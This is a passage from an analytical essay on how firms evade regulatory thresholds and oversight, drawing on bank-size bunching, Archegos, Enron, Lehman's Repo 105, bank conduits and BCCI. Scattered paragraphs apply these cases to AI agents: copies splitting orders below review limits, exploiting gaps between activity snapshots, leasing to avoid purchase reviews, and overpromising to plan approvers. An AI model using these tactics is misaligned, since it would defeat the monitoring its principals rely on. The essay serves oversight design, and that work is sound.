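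More worryingly, the chance that a construction contract just below the threshold went to a company with anonymous owners roughly tripled after the reform, rising by almost 3 percentage points. These companies had issued bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them, and nobody recorded the holders. The contracts they won just below the threshold cost about 9 percentage points more, relative to the estimate, than contracts of the same estimated value that went to traceable firms, though some of that gap may reflect differences in the work. An overseer can't add up contracts by owner when the owners are unknown, so anonymity makes it harder to catch an owner who keeps each contract below the threshold. When the Czech government later proposed to raise the threshold, *Netransparentnost verejnych zakazek* (2016), a policy study from IDEA at CERGE-EI, predicted that a larger share of contracts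 would have manipulated values.

American banks face thresholds that are much harder to avoid by splitting. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and more still above $50 billion. It counts the consolidated assets of the group's top company, so dividing a bank into subsidiaries doesn't bring it under a threshold. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found that banks limited their size instead, clustering just below both thresholds but not below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began. From the size of the cluster, Alvero and colleagues estimate that the rules at $10 billion cost a bank 0.41 percent of its yearly profits, so little that only banks that would otherwise have had up to about $11 billion in assets found it worth shrinking.

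When regulators later moved the thresholds, the clusters moved too. Siedlarek and Wang's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Cleveland Fed, 2026) covers 2016 to 2023, when regulators dropped the $50 billion threshold and introduced new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. Bunching below $50 billion fell, and banks began to gather below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. There were too few observations to judge the highest threshold. Banks still wanted to stay below the thresholds even though regulators added up assets by group, but they could no longer do it the easiest way, by splitting into several firms. Unlike a firm that splits into five, a bank that really shrinks to $9.9 billion poses less of the risk that the rule addresses.

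### A position spread over several banks

Fragmentation can work without a threshold, as the collapse of Archegos Capital Management showed in March 2021. Archegos was a New York firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. It bet heavily on a few stocks, mostly through total return swaps. In such a contract, a bank pays its client any gains on a share, and the client pays the bank any losses plus a fee. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so the client never appears as their owner. Investors with more than 5 percent of a listed American company generally have to disclose their stake, but cash-settled swaps generally didn't count toward the 5 percent.

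The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Archegos and Hwang in April 2022. According to the SEC, the firm had about $1.5 billion of its own and $10 billion of market exposure in March 2020, and a year later it had more than $36 billion of its own and $160 billion of exposure. Archegos had spread the swaps over several banks, each of which had a record of only its own contracts with the firm.

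The client's total position mattered to every bank. Suppose a bank holds 5 percent of a company's shares against a client's swaps, and the market can absorb 1 percent a day without a steep fall in the price. The bank can sell its shares in five days. If five other banks hold the same amount for the same client, all six need thirty days to sell, and those that sell last get a much worse price. A bank that sees only its own contracts would therefore ask for too little collateral.

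When the prices of its main stocks fell in late March, Archegos couldn't meet its banks' demands for more collateral. It called the banks together on March 25 and told them that it had about $120 billion of gross exposure and $9 billion to $10 billion of equity left, according to findings that a committee of Credit Suisse's board published in July 2021. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

Fragmentation only partly explains why the banks failed to stop Archegos. The SEC alleged that Archegos had misled its banks about how large and concentrated its positions were, and in July 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation. Archegos needed to lie because a bank that sees one piece can still ask about the rest. Credit Suisse's committee also put much of the blame on the bank itself, whose managers had done little when Archegos repeatedly exceeded internal risk limits. So one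 bank had enough information to justify stepping in, even though it saw only part of Archegos's positions. Still, a dangerous client was probably easier to tolerate when the worst of the danger was on other banks' books.

### Stakes of less than half

Owners can divide a stake in a company as well as the company itself. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that can't receive certain American goods without a license. A listed company could get around the license requirement through an affiliate that was not on the list. *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025), a client note from the law firm Cassidy Levy, describes the rule that BIS issued in September 2025 as a response to this loophole.

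Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the affiliates rule extends the restrictions to any entity in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, "individually or in aggregate". BIS modeled it on a rule that the Treasury has long used for sanctions. The words "in aggregate" are meant to address fragmentation. If three listed companies each own 20 percent of a chip distributor, none of them reaches the threshold alone, but the rule restricts the distributor because their stakes add up to 60 percent. Listed parties can still keep the distributor outside the automatic restriction by holding their combined stake at 49 percent, even if they have great influence over what it does.

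The rule applied for only about six weeks. In November 2025 the United States suspended it for a year in exchange for China suspending export controls on rare earths, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027, so the rule was still not in force in early December 2026. The American government had a way to add up the pieces but suspended it in a trade negotiation, which shows that an overseer's response to fragmentation can depend on matters unrelated to whether the response works.

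A newer control on advanced chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026, applies to data centers that provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers a company if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule sets no ownership percentage to stay just below, but somebody has to decide which company is the ultimate parent, which may be hard when no owner has a majority. Both rules show that officials took split ownership seriously. This is much weaker evidence than Onji's, since a rule against a practice doesn't show how common the practice is.

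### What splitting gives up

Splitting has costs that deter many firms, and one of them is the loss of scale. In the bank model of Alvero and colleagues, this loss grows quickly: a bank that shrinks by a factor of e^Δ keeps a fraction (1 + Δ)e^−Δ of its profits. A bank that would naturally have $11 billion in assets loses about 0.4 percent of its profits by shrinking to $10 billion, roughly the same as the 0.41 percent that the rules would cost it. A bank that would have $20 billion loses about 15 percent by shrinking to that size, so it is clearly better off paying the cost of the rules.

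An owner loses less by splitting an activity than by shrinking it, because the owner keeps all the pieces and gives up only the advantages of running them as one. But the supply of parts that are easy to separate seems limited. Japanese groups often separated their transport divisions, which depended relatively little on the rest of the business. The creation of new subsidiaries had begun to slow by the autumn of 1990, about a year before the government reduced the tax advantage. Onji attributes this to groups having already split off whatever was cheap to separate. In 1990 tax-motivated splitting cost the government about 22 billion yen ($152 million), only 3.4 percent of the total cost of its favorable treatment of small businesses.

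Splitting also leaves a visible cluster just below the threshold, which is how researchers outside government could detect it. The cluster's usefulness to an overseer varies greatly. The Czech figures imply that about three quarters of the construction contracts in the band below the threshold would not have been there without the reform, so an inspector who opened files from that band at random would usually find a manipulated one. In Japan the excess was only about one company in nine, so a tax inspector would have spent most visits on honest firms that happened to be that size. Statistical tests can make better use of such clusters, but a cluster alone doesn't show who was avoiding the threshold.

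Somebody also has to coordinate the pieces, and an overseer can look for signs of that, such as the telephone number that the trucking group's two subsidiaries shared. Archegos and the owner of the twelve lenders each needed a record of the total. Any bank that saw Archegos's record would have known the full size of its positions.

### Copies instead of companies

An AI agent can run as many copies of itself at once as its computing power and permissions allow, which weakens each of these constraints to a different extent. Splitting skilled work among copies loses little of the benefit of scale, because every copy has all of the model's abilities. But each copy may lack context that the others have built up. A copy negotiating with one supplier doesn't know what another has just learned from a competitor, and passing this on takes time and leaves a record. Splitting repetitive tasks, such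 as placing small orders, may lose almost nothing.

When extra pieces cost little, each one can also be much smaller. The owner in the turnover example used five firms because each one cost money, and the same expense makes real firms cluster just below a limit. If an extra piece costs less than about 0.9 a year, it is worth using fifty pieces of 9 each. No piece is then near the threshold of 100, so there is no cluster to find. Linking two pieces no longer reveals a breach either, because they total 18, and the overseer would have to link twelve to exceed 100.

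Lowering the threshold to catch such small pieces would also flag many legitimate actions. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1970. Inflation has in effect lowered that threshold, since the original limit would be more than $80,000 today, according to ICLE's *Regulatory Tripwires*. The paper argues that the resulting increase in reports on small transactions may make suspicious ones harder to find.

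Coordination may become harder to observe as well. Copies of the same model that face the same limit are likely to respond in the same way, much as drivers who have never met all slow down before the same speed camera. If each copy has learned to keep its orders below $10,000, the company's total spending can escape review without any copy messaging another. Asking the copies wouldn't help much, because a copy that knows only its own orders can answer every question truthfully. Archegos, by contrast, had to lie when its banks asked about its other positions, and those lies became part of a criminal case. This applies only to simple conduct, however. When the gain depends on the total, as it did with Archegos's position, something has to keep track of that total.

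The overseer has a large advantage over a tax office because an agent's copies run on somebody's computers and under somebody's account. A company that deploys an agent can log what every copy does and add it up. It doesn't need to search for links between strangers, provided that its limits apply to all copies together rather than to each one separately. The advantage shrinks if the copies run with several providers and each sees only its own share, as each bank did with Archegos.

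Even with a complete log, an overseer must decide what to add up. A company that totals its agent's spending by supplier will miss a large purchase that the agent has divided among ten suppliers, and one that totals it by type of goods will miss a growing dependence on a single supplier. Likewise, the $240 million debt in the lending example appears only when someone totals debt by borrower. Spending and debt can be added because both are measured in money, but the individually permitted steps of a harmful plan, such as reading a file, sending a message and changing a setting, have no common unit.

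## New financial instruments that change what regulators see

An agent can split an activity into pieces that stay in the same legal category, or it can move the whole activity into a category with lighter rules. For example, if a company's monitor examines every purchase above $10,000, a purchasing agent can lease a $15,000 machine for its entire working life. The company bears almost the same cost and risk as if it had bought the machine, but the machine never appears among the purchases the monitor examines.

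Finance offers many substitutes of this kind, and some are very old. Partnoy cites research on financiers in ancient Israel who got around a ban on interest by using options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Suppose a lender wants to earn 10 percent on $100 where interest is illegal. The lender buys a field from the borrower for $100 and gets the right to sell it back in a year for $110. The borrower gets the right to buy it back then at the same price. After a year, the lender sells the field back if it is worth less than $110, and the borrower buys it back if it is worth more. Either way, the borrower ends up with the field and the lender with $110, but the contracts record a sale and two options rather than a loan with interest.

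### A cycle of rules and substitutes

In the late 1970s the economist Edward Kane began to describe such avoidance as one stage of a cycle he called the regulatory dialectic. A rule makes a product more expensive, and firms develop a substitute that the rule does not cover. The regulator then extends or abandons the rule, which starts the next round. Kane expected firms to adapt faster than regulators.

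For decades, American regulators capped the interest that banks could pay on savings accounts. By 1981 Treasury bills paid more than twice the cap, and savers were moving their money into money market funds, which bought short-term debt and passed on the interest. A share in such a fund worked much like a savings account, but it was legally an investment, so the cap did not apply. In 1982 Congress let banks offer accounts that could compete with the funds.

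The economist Merton Miller argued in *Financial Innovation* (1986) that regulation and taxes had been the main cause of the successful financial innovations of the previous twenty years. He considered an innovation significant only if it kept growing after the original rule or tax had gone. Eurobonds, which companies sell outside the country whose currency they borrow, passed this test. An American tax on interest paid to foreigners drove much of their early growth, and the market survived the tax's repeal in 1984. The test is only a rough guide to usefulness, though, because an instrument can outlive one rule by helping people avoid another. Many Eurobonds belonged to whoever held the certificate, which attracted investors who were hiding income from their own tax authorities.

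Competition normally eliminates the profit from exploiting a price difference. If a good costs $1 in one market and $2 in another, traders buy it in the first and sell it in the second until the prices meet. Partnoy points out that this doesn't happen when a rule causes the difference. If one version of a good carries a $1 tax and an equivalent version does not, trading can't remove the tax, so the gap lasts until the law changes. The potential saving therefore doesn't shrink as more people switch to the untaxed version. Partnoy suggests that some people still choose the taxed version because they have moral objections, fear a later penalty, or don't know about the alternative.

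### Enron's partners

Enron, an American energy company, used special purpose entities to keep debts and losses out of its accounts before it went bankrupt in December 2001. A committee of its board, chaired by the law school dean William Powers, published a report on these entities in February 2002. Accounting practice at the time let a company leave such an entity out of its accounts if outside investors controlled it and had put at risk equity worth at least 3 percent of its assets.

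In 1997 Enron wanted to replace its partner in a joint venture called JEDI without adding JEDI's debts to its own. Chewco, an entity managed by an Enron employee, bought the partner's share for $383 million. At that price, Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity to keep the debts off Enron's accounts. Barclays lent nearly all of this money to Chewco's owners but demanded $6.6 million in cash as security. More than half of the supposed equity was therefore never at risk, so JEDI's debts belonged in Enron's accounts. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts, adding $628 million to its reported debt for 2000 and cutting its profits for 1997 to 2000 by about $405 million.

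Four other entities, the Raptors, were supposed to compensate Enron if certain investments lost value. Such a hedge normally works because the other party has its own money, but the Raptors depended mostly on Enron's shares. Suppose an investment loses $100 million, and the entity that must cover the loss owns only Enron shares, whose value has fallen from $150 million to $75 million. The entity can pay at most $75 million, so the hedge fails when Enron needs it. According to the Powers report, the Raptors raised Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001.

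The arrangements cost Enron's shareholders money because insiders took a share. The Powers report estimated that Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, made at least $30 million from partnerships that did business with Enron, including one that invested in the Raptors. Partnoy notes that complex structures for avoiding taxes can also make it harder for owners to monitor managers, and Enron's structures seem to have had that effect.

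Enron's filings mentioned deals with partnerships run by a senior officer, but the Powers report found the descriptions too obscure to convey what was going on. The Raptors were exposed because they ran out of money when both Enron's shares and the investments fell in 2001. That October, the company announced a $544 million charge, linked mainly to closing the Raptors. Journalists and the SEC soon began asking about the partnerships, and the review that followed uncovered the problem with Chewco.

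Partnoy thinks Enron's dealings began as regulatory arbitrage and turned out to be fraud. His test of reasonable belief is hard to apply when the rules are unsettled, but Chewco seems an easier case because the 3 percent threshold was numerical and Chewco didn't meet it.

### Conduits that left the risk with the bank

Enron's collapse led American accounting standard-setters to review similar but far larger vehicles at banks. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, meaning the owners' money, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors do. Before 2007, the requirement was roughly $8 for every $100 of ordinary loans. A bank could reduce it through securitization, or packaging loans and selling claims on them to investors. If the investors bear the losses, the bank no longer needs capital against those loans.

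In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied vehicles that won this relief while the banks kept the losses. These special purpose entities, called conduits, bought loans and securities with three to five years to run. They paid for them by selling commercial paper, mainly to money market funds. This short-term debt usually fell due within 30 days, so each month the conduits repaid the old paper by selling new paper. By July 2007 they had about $1.3 trillion of paper outstanding, more than the total of outstanding US Treasury bills.

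Investors considered the paper safe because a sponsor, usually a large bank, guaranteed it. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay the paper whatever happened to the conduit's assets, and it had to hold as much capital as if it owned the assets. A liquidity guarantee required the bank to repay only if the assets were not in default. American regulators regarded this as protection against a temporary cash shortage and at first required no capital for it.

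The banks' lawyers removed most of the difference by defining default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Suppose bad news about mortgages arrives and investors refuse to buy new paper. Within 30 days, all the old paper falls due and the bank repays it in full. The assets count as in default only three months later, when late payments pass the agreed limit. By then the investors have left, and the bank bears the loss. In January 2007, liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent of all conduit paper.

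Banks saved more on capital by using conduits than they earned from them. A bank with $1 billion of loans on its own books needed about $80 million of capital. Assuming capital costs 5 percentage points more than debt, Acharya and colleagues estimate that funding the loans through a conduit saved about $4 million a year. The few banks that published their conduit income earned only about $1 million a year per billion. With full capital requirements, conduits would have lost about $3 million a year per billion, so they were profitable only because of the gap in the rules.

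The accounting review threatened this business because in 2003 the standard-setters told American banks to bring conduits onto their balance sheets. A bank could avoid this by selling an outsider notes that would absorb the conduit's expected loss. The assets had rarely defaulted, so the expected loss was tiny, perhaps a thousandth of the assets. At that rate, Citibank would have needed to sell only about $93 million of notes to remove the $93 billion of assets in two of its conduits from its accounts. It did restructure the two conduits, which left less than $1 billion on its balance sheet. In July 2004 American regulators also made the lighter capital treatment permanent, though they now required a tenth of the normal amount. Conduits had stopped growing when the review began, and they grew quickly again after this decision.

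Other comparisons point to the same motive. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduits, and their banks sponsored none. Elsewhere, banks with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. This pattern did not hold for credit guarantees, which protected investors almost identically but saved no capital. Partnoy cites a similar finding that banks short of capital made more use of trust-preferred securities, another instrument that helped banks meet capital rules.

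Regulators must have known how conduits worked, since they had ruled on them and the rating agency Moody's had described the capital savings in print. But anyone who judged a bank by its regulatory capital ratio was misled. At the start of 2007, the ten largest conduit sponsors all reported ratios between 7.7 and 10.7 percent. One of them, the Dutch bank ABN Amro, had $31 billion of capital and sponsored conduits with $69 billion of commercial paper, but these conduits hardly affected its ratio.

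Everyone else found out on August 9, 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits had to pay on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and by December the market for conduits' paper had shrunk by a third. Investors were repaid on 97.5 percent of the paper, and none of the paper with a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted. If the assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors only $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. These totals are rough because Acharya and colleagues had to assume the loss rates, but the evidence that sponsors bore most of the losses is much stronger.

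Shareholders may have understood conduits less well than regulators did. Acharya and colleagues found no link between a bank's conduits and its share price from January to July 2007. In the three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equaled its equity returned 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a bank without conduits, and over all of August the gap was 2.3 points. Investors may have needed several weeks to work out what the guarantees meant, although other news could also have affected prices that month.

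### A loan that Lehman recorded as a sale

The investment bank Lehman Brothers also hid much of its borrowing from its regulators. Like its competitors, Lehman borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a typical repo, it handed over $102 of bonds, received $100 in cash and promised to buy the bonds back a few days later for slightly more than $100. This is a loan secured by the bonds, so both the bonds and the debt appear on the borrower's balance sheet.

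*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), a court-ordered investigation of Lehman's bankruptcy, describes a variant that Lehman called Repo 105. Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for each $100 in cash and used the larger margin to justify recording the deal as a sale. The bonds left its balance sheet, and no debt appeared on it. Lehman then used the cash to repay other debts. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed again to buy the bonds back.

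The effect on leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its owners' money, is easy to work out. A firm with $160 billion of assets and $10 billion of its own money has a leverage of 16. If it raises $20 billion through an ordinary repo and repays other debts, its leverage is still 16. If it records the repo as a sale, its assets fall to about $140 billion and its leverage to 14, although it owes as much as before. Valukas gives these figures for Lehman's last three published quarters:

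| End of quarter | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

According to papers at Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, anything that moved this ratio by 0.1 was generally considered material. Lehman's use of Repo 105 also depended heavily on the calendar. It fell from $49.1 billion on February 29 to $12.75 billion on March 14, then rose to $50.4 billion by the end of May. Lehman regularly broke its internal rule against large spikes at the end of a period. Valukas saw no reason for such a rule except to keep the transactions from attracting attention.

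Repo 105 did nothing about the assets that worried investors. Lehman had trouble selling its property loans without large losses, and it found no one willing to take its less liquid assets through Repo 105. The bonds it used were mostly easy to sell, and it could have borrowed against them more cheaply in an ordinary repo, often from the same lenders. One executive, Kaushik Amin, told Valukas that the extra cost was negligible, but the day before a quarter ended, he had written, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Lehman paid more for the same cash and got only the accounting treatment in return, which is good evidence of its motive.

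Lehman's directors, the rating agencies and government regulators all told Valukas that they hadn't known about Repo 105. They couldn't have learned of it from the published accounts, which stated that Lehman treated its repos as loans. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, did know, and a Lehman executive, Matthew Lee, had raised the subject with the firm a few months before the bankruptcy. Valukas concluded that there were grounds for a malpractice claim against Ernst & Young. Like Credit Suisse with Archegos, the auditor had enough information to act.

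Valukas's team came across Repo 105 while studying Lehman's internal audits, after the bank had failed. According to The Economist's *Oh, brother* (2010), the investigation took more than a year and covered an estimated 34 million pages. No regulator could review a healthy bank so thoroughly every quarter. Checking daily balances would have taken less work and shown the pattern within months. An AI agent that learned when its company took snapshots of its activity could exploit the gaps between them in the same way.

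Lehman designed Repo 105 around a new accounting standard that took effect in September 2000. Its department heads met to discuss how the standard could help them manage the balance sheet, and the program was running by the end of 2001. Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 technically complied with the standard, because failing to disclose it could mislead investors either way. Compliance would not have made it harmless. The conduits followed rules that regulators had expressly confirmed, and they still did far more damage than Chewco, which broke a rule.

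### Products that households couldn't compare

Enron, Lehman and the conduits are a poor sample for judging the usual purpose of financial complexity, because investigators mostly study instruments that fail. In *Catering to investors through product complexity*, Célérier and Vallée (2016) examined a whole market, using data on about 55,000 structured products that European banks sold to households between 2002 and 2010. These products pay out according to a formula, usually based on share prices.

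Fixeo, a product the French bank Credit Agricole sold in 2010, shows how the formulas work. Suppose a customer invests €1,000. If the Euro Stoxx 50 share index is at or above its starting level after eighteen months, the product ends and pays €1,120. Otherwise it runs for three years, then pays €1,240 if the index is at or above its starting level, or €1,000 if the index is lower but has kept at least 60 percent of its value. If the index has fallen further, the customer bears the full loss, so a 45 percent drop leaves €550.

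Célérier and Vallée used software to measure complexity by the number of features in the formula, the number of scenarios and the length of the description. Fixeo has three features, four scenarios and a 636-character description. An older German product that guaranteed the customer's money and added half of any rise in the same index has one feature, one scenario and a 226-character description. By these measures, complexity rose by more than 15 percent over the period, and the financial crisis hardly interrupted the rise.

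More complex products advertised better returns. The headline rate, meaning the yearly return in the best case, averaged 8.2 percent, while ordinary five-year interest rates averaged 3.7 percent. Each extra feature was associated with a headline rate about 0.3 percentage points higher. More complex products were also more likely to expose buyers to losing their whole investment. When interest rates fell by one percentage point, headline rates fell by only about a third of a point, and products became riskier.

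Célérier and Vallée measured the banks' profit on 141 of the products by comparing their price with the estimated cost of reproducing them in the market. The hidden margin averaged 0.76 percent a year, and each extra feature added about 0.34 percentage points. The fees that banks disclosed did not rise with complexity. Products that had already matured earned an average of 2 percent a year, 1.7 points less than a risk-free investment. In the regression results, each extra feature was associated with a yearly return about 0.4 points lower, although the paper's text gives 0.58.

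*Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, the published version of Célérier and Vallée's study (2017), concludes that complexity is a by-product of banks catering to buyers who want high yields. A bank can advertise 8 percent if it attaches enough conditions to make paying 8 percent unlikely, and each condition makes the formula longer. Célérier and Vallée doubt that complexity arises from giving each household the mix of risk and return that suits it. Savings banks, which mainly serve rural and low- to middle-income customers, sold the most complex products, so under that explanation these customers would need to have had the most intricate preferences. Many features also had no clear effect on risk.

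This counts against the idea that banks build complex products mainly to get past regulators, at least in this market, because the buyer was the one who failed to see the cost. Even so, Célérier and Vallée think a 2007 European directive that made sellers disclose their fees may have encouraged them to hide more of their margin inside the formula. The same directive required sellers to check whether complex products suited their customers, but most structured products had the legal form of a regulated fund and therefore counted as "non-complex". The study covers only products for households, so it offers little evidence on whether Miller's claim holds for deals between banks and companies.

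Someone who approves an AI agent's plans may be in much the same position as these households. If approval depends mostly on a plan's promised result, training could reward an agent for promising more and adding conditions that the approver skims over.

### Instruments that moved risk usefully

Some new instruments do transfer risk to people who can bear it better. A gas supplier loses income in a warm winter, and since 1997 it has been able to buy weather derivatives, contracts that pay out when temperatures depart from an agreed level. *Risk Management and Firm Value* (Pérez-González and Yun, 2013) used the arrival of these contracts to study American energy companies. By removing a real risk, the contracts raised valuations and investment, and companies whose income depended heavily on the weather benefited most.

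Securitization has helped borrowers too. In *Securitization and the Declining Impact of Bank Finance on Loan Supply*, Loutskina and Strahan (2009) compared American mortgages that banks could easily sell with mortgages too large for the main buyers. A bank's own funding had much more influence on whether it approved the large ones. Being able to sell loans therefore made it easier for a bank that was short of cash to offer mortgages. Unlike most conduits, these sales could pass on the risk as well as the loans.

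Avoiding a bad rule can be useful. Partnoy's example is the exchange-traded fund, a basket of investments that people can trade all day like a share. It grew partly because ordinary American mutual funds must price their shares at the end of the day, which is costly. Whether avoiding this rule was harmful depends on whether the rule was worth its cost. Partnoy applies the same reasoning to regulatory arbitrage generally, and adds that avoidance at least shows how expensive firms find a rule.

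Miller became a prominent defender of derivatives and argued that they had made the world safer. Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chair, was more skeptical. In 2009 he recalled asking a Nobel laureate who had helped invent financial engineering what it did for the economy. The laureate replied that it did nothing except move profits around the financial system, and that it was "a lot of intellectual fun". Partnoy suspects that the laureate was Miller.

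The same contract can serve a real need or help its user evade oversight, so an overseer needs to know what the user gains from it besides lighter scrutiny. If a company needs a $15,000 machine for six months, its purchasing agent is probably right to lease it. But if the company will use the machine for ten years and the lease costs $25,000, the agent has spent about $10,000 of the company's money to avoid a purchase review.

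## Spreading activity across jurisdictions and legal entities

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) hid its losses by spreading ordinary loans and deposits over so many companies, countries and auditors that no overseer could see them all. *The BCCI Affair* (Kerry and Brown, 1992), a report to the US Senate, concluded that the bank's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, had conceived this structure "for the specific purpose of evading regulation or control by governments". That makes BCCI one of the clearest large-scale examples of engineered complexity.

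### A bank with two homes

BCCI started in Luxembourg in 1972. Within a few years Abedi put a holding company above the bank and split the bank in two. One half kept its head office in Luxembourg and had most of its branches in Europe and the Middle East. The other half had its head office in Grand Cayman and operated mainly in poorer countries. The group eventually did business in 73 countries, and its managers ran most of it from London.

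Neither of BCCI's home countries, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, supervised the whole group. According to testimony in *The Regulators*, a chapter of the Senate report, the Luxembourg authorities provided no consolidated supervision because BCCI's Luxembourg companies did no banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed. BCCI also divided its audits between Price Waterhouse, which audited the Cayman bank, and Ernst & Whinney, which audited other parts of the group. Neither firm had the right to audit everything.

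Suppose a banking group splits its business between a Cayman bank and a Luxembourg bank, each with its own auditor, and the Cayman bank has lent $100 million to a borrower who can't repay. The Luxembourg bank lends $100 million to a friendly company, which pays off the borrower's debt. The Cayman auditor sees a repaid loan, and the Luxembourg auditor sees a new loan with no late payments. When the new loan falls due, the Cayman bank lends to another friendly company, which repays the Luxembourg bank. The group has lost $100 million, but only an auditor with both sets of books could see that the group's own money repaid each loan.

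Price Waterhouse eventually found that BCCI had routed money in circles through its affiliates. The bank had also invented loans and left deposits out of its books. About $600 million of the fraud went through the accounts of ICIC, a Cayman group whose funds BCCI controlled. Price Waterhouse's Cayman office approved the accounts for 1987, 1988 and 1989 without properly disclosing the link between BCCI and ICIC. A British disciplinary body later imposed a £150,000 fine and £825,000 in costs for this, according to Accountancy Age's *BCCI* (2006).

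BCCI paid little attention to the divisions it showed to outsiders. *BCCI's Criminality*, another chapter of the report, quotes the bank's liquidators, who concluded that in several respects the group seemed to have run its affairs "as a single entity". This saved BCCI much of the work of coordinating separate companies, but it also left the bank with very poor records. Even insiders had a limited view of the bank. Masihur Rahman, the chief financial officer, testified that he had no access to the loan files in BCCI's branches and relied on local auditors to check them.

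### How much the structure explains

Price Waterhouse audited the consolidated accounts of the whole BCCI group from 1987, but it kept certifying them and did not alert regulators until early 1990. The earlier split between auditors was therefore probably not BCCI's only protection, because ending it should have exposed the fraud quickly.

Price Waterhouse was itself a group of 26 separate firms, each with its own clients and records. The British firm knew before 1990 about gross irregularities in loans connected to First American, an American banking group that BCCI secretly owned, but didn't tell its American affiliate. As a result, the American firm didn't learn what BCCI was really doing, even though it audited the bank's US branches diligently. Another, simpler explanation is that auditors ignored what they could see. *The BCCI Affair* lists warning signs from the bank's early years,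 and loans from BCCI to two Price Waterhouse partnerships in the Caribbean.

American agencies also failed to share information. BCCI wanted to own American banks, but regulators distrusted it, so it bought them through nominees, people who hold shares in their own names for someone else. In 1981 the Federal Reserve approved the takeover of the company that became First American after the buyers and their lawyers falsely assured it that BCCI was not involved. By 1985, six years before BCCI closed, the CIA knew that BCCI was the real buyer. It told the Treasury and the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, but neither was responsible for First American. It didn't tell the Federal Reserve. BCCI had not created the divisions between these agencies, but they helped it as much as the divisions in its own structure did.

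BCCI also relied on bribery, lies and well-connected lawyers, and one case cannot show how long its structure would have worked without them. British confidentiality law also hindered the Senate's investigation of the bank, because Price Waterhouse's British firm cited it when refusing to hand over its audit reports.

A local prosecutor did more than any bank regulator to end BCCI's fraud. Federal prosecutors in Florida had charged the bank with laundering drug money in 1988, but they missed the importance of what they learned about First American, and a plea agreement in January 1990 let the bank stay open. Robert Morgenthau, the district attorney in Manhattan, began investigating in 1989 on information from Kerry's subcommittee. His questions led the auditors to look harder and the Federal Reserve to revive a dormant inquiry. An informant also helped direct the auditors, according to The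 Independent. After reporting the losses, Price Waterhouse joined the Bank of England and BCCI's majority shareholders in Abu Dhabi in a plan to reorganize the bank quietly. Criminal charges in New York would have started a run on the bank and wrecked this plan. Regulators closed BCCI around the world on July 5, 1991.

If an agent operates in many countries, officials in each one see less of its activity, but there are also more officials who may start asking questions. A serious charge in one country can bring down a bank everywhere. An agent would be less exposed to this risk if its creditors couldn't suddenly withdraw their money, or if its parts didn't depend on one another's reputation.

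Overseers responded by strengthening consolidated supervision. The Basel Committee, a forum of bank supervisors, had recommended it in 1983, but that did not stop BCCI. In 1992 the committee set minimum standards under which every international bank should have a capable home supervisor for the whole group, and other countries could restrict a bank that lacked one. A 1991 American law closed the gap that had left BCCI's state-licensed branches largely outside the Federal Reserve's supervision. In a letter to the New York Times, reported by The Independent, Rahman wrote that a college of regulators had supervised BCCI since 1987, with the Bank of England effectively in charge. Rahman was accusing the Bank of England of negligence and had reason to shift blame, but if the account is right, regular meetings between supervisors were not enough.

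### Companies for sale by email

Abedi needed prominent friends to acquire banks secretly, but a shell company, which has no real business of its own, is much easier to acquire. Thousands of firms, called corporate service providers, set up companies for customers, and international standards require them to identify those customers. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether providers do so in *Global Shell Games* (2012). The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries.

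In 48 percent of the replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents at all. At that rate, a customer needs on average fewer than five replies to find a provider that asks for none, and has a 92 percent chance of finding one within ten. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, so an agent looking for secrecy would not necessarily need to use a tax haven.

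The researchers varied the emails at random, so they could also measure what made providers more or less careful. Mentioning the international rules had no significant effect, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Providers asked for certified documents much less often when the customer offered to pay extra to avoid the rules. They were less likely to reply to customers whose profile suggested a link to terrorism, and less likely to offer them an anonymous company. They also replied less often to customers who looked like corruption risks, but the providers that did reply were less likely to ask for certified documents.

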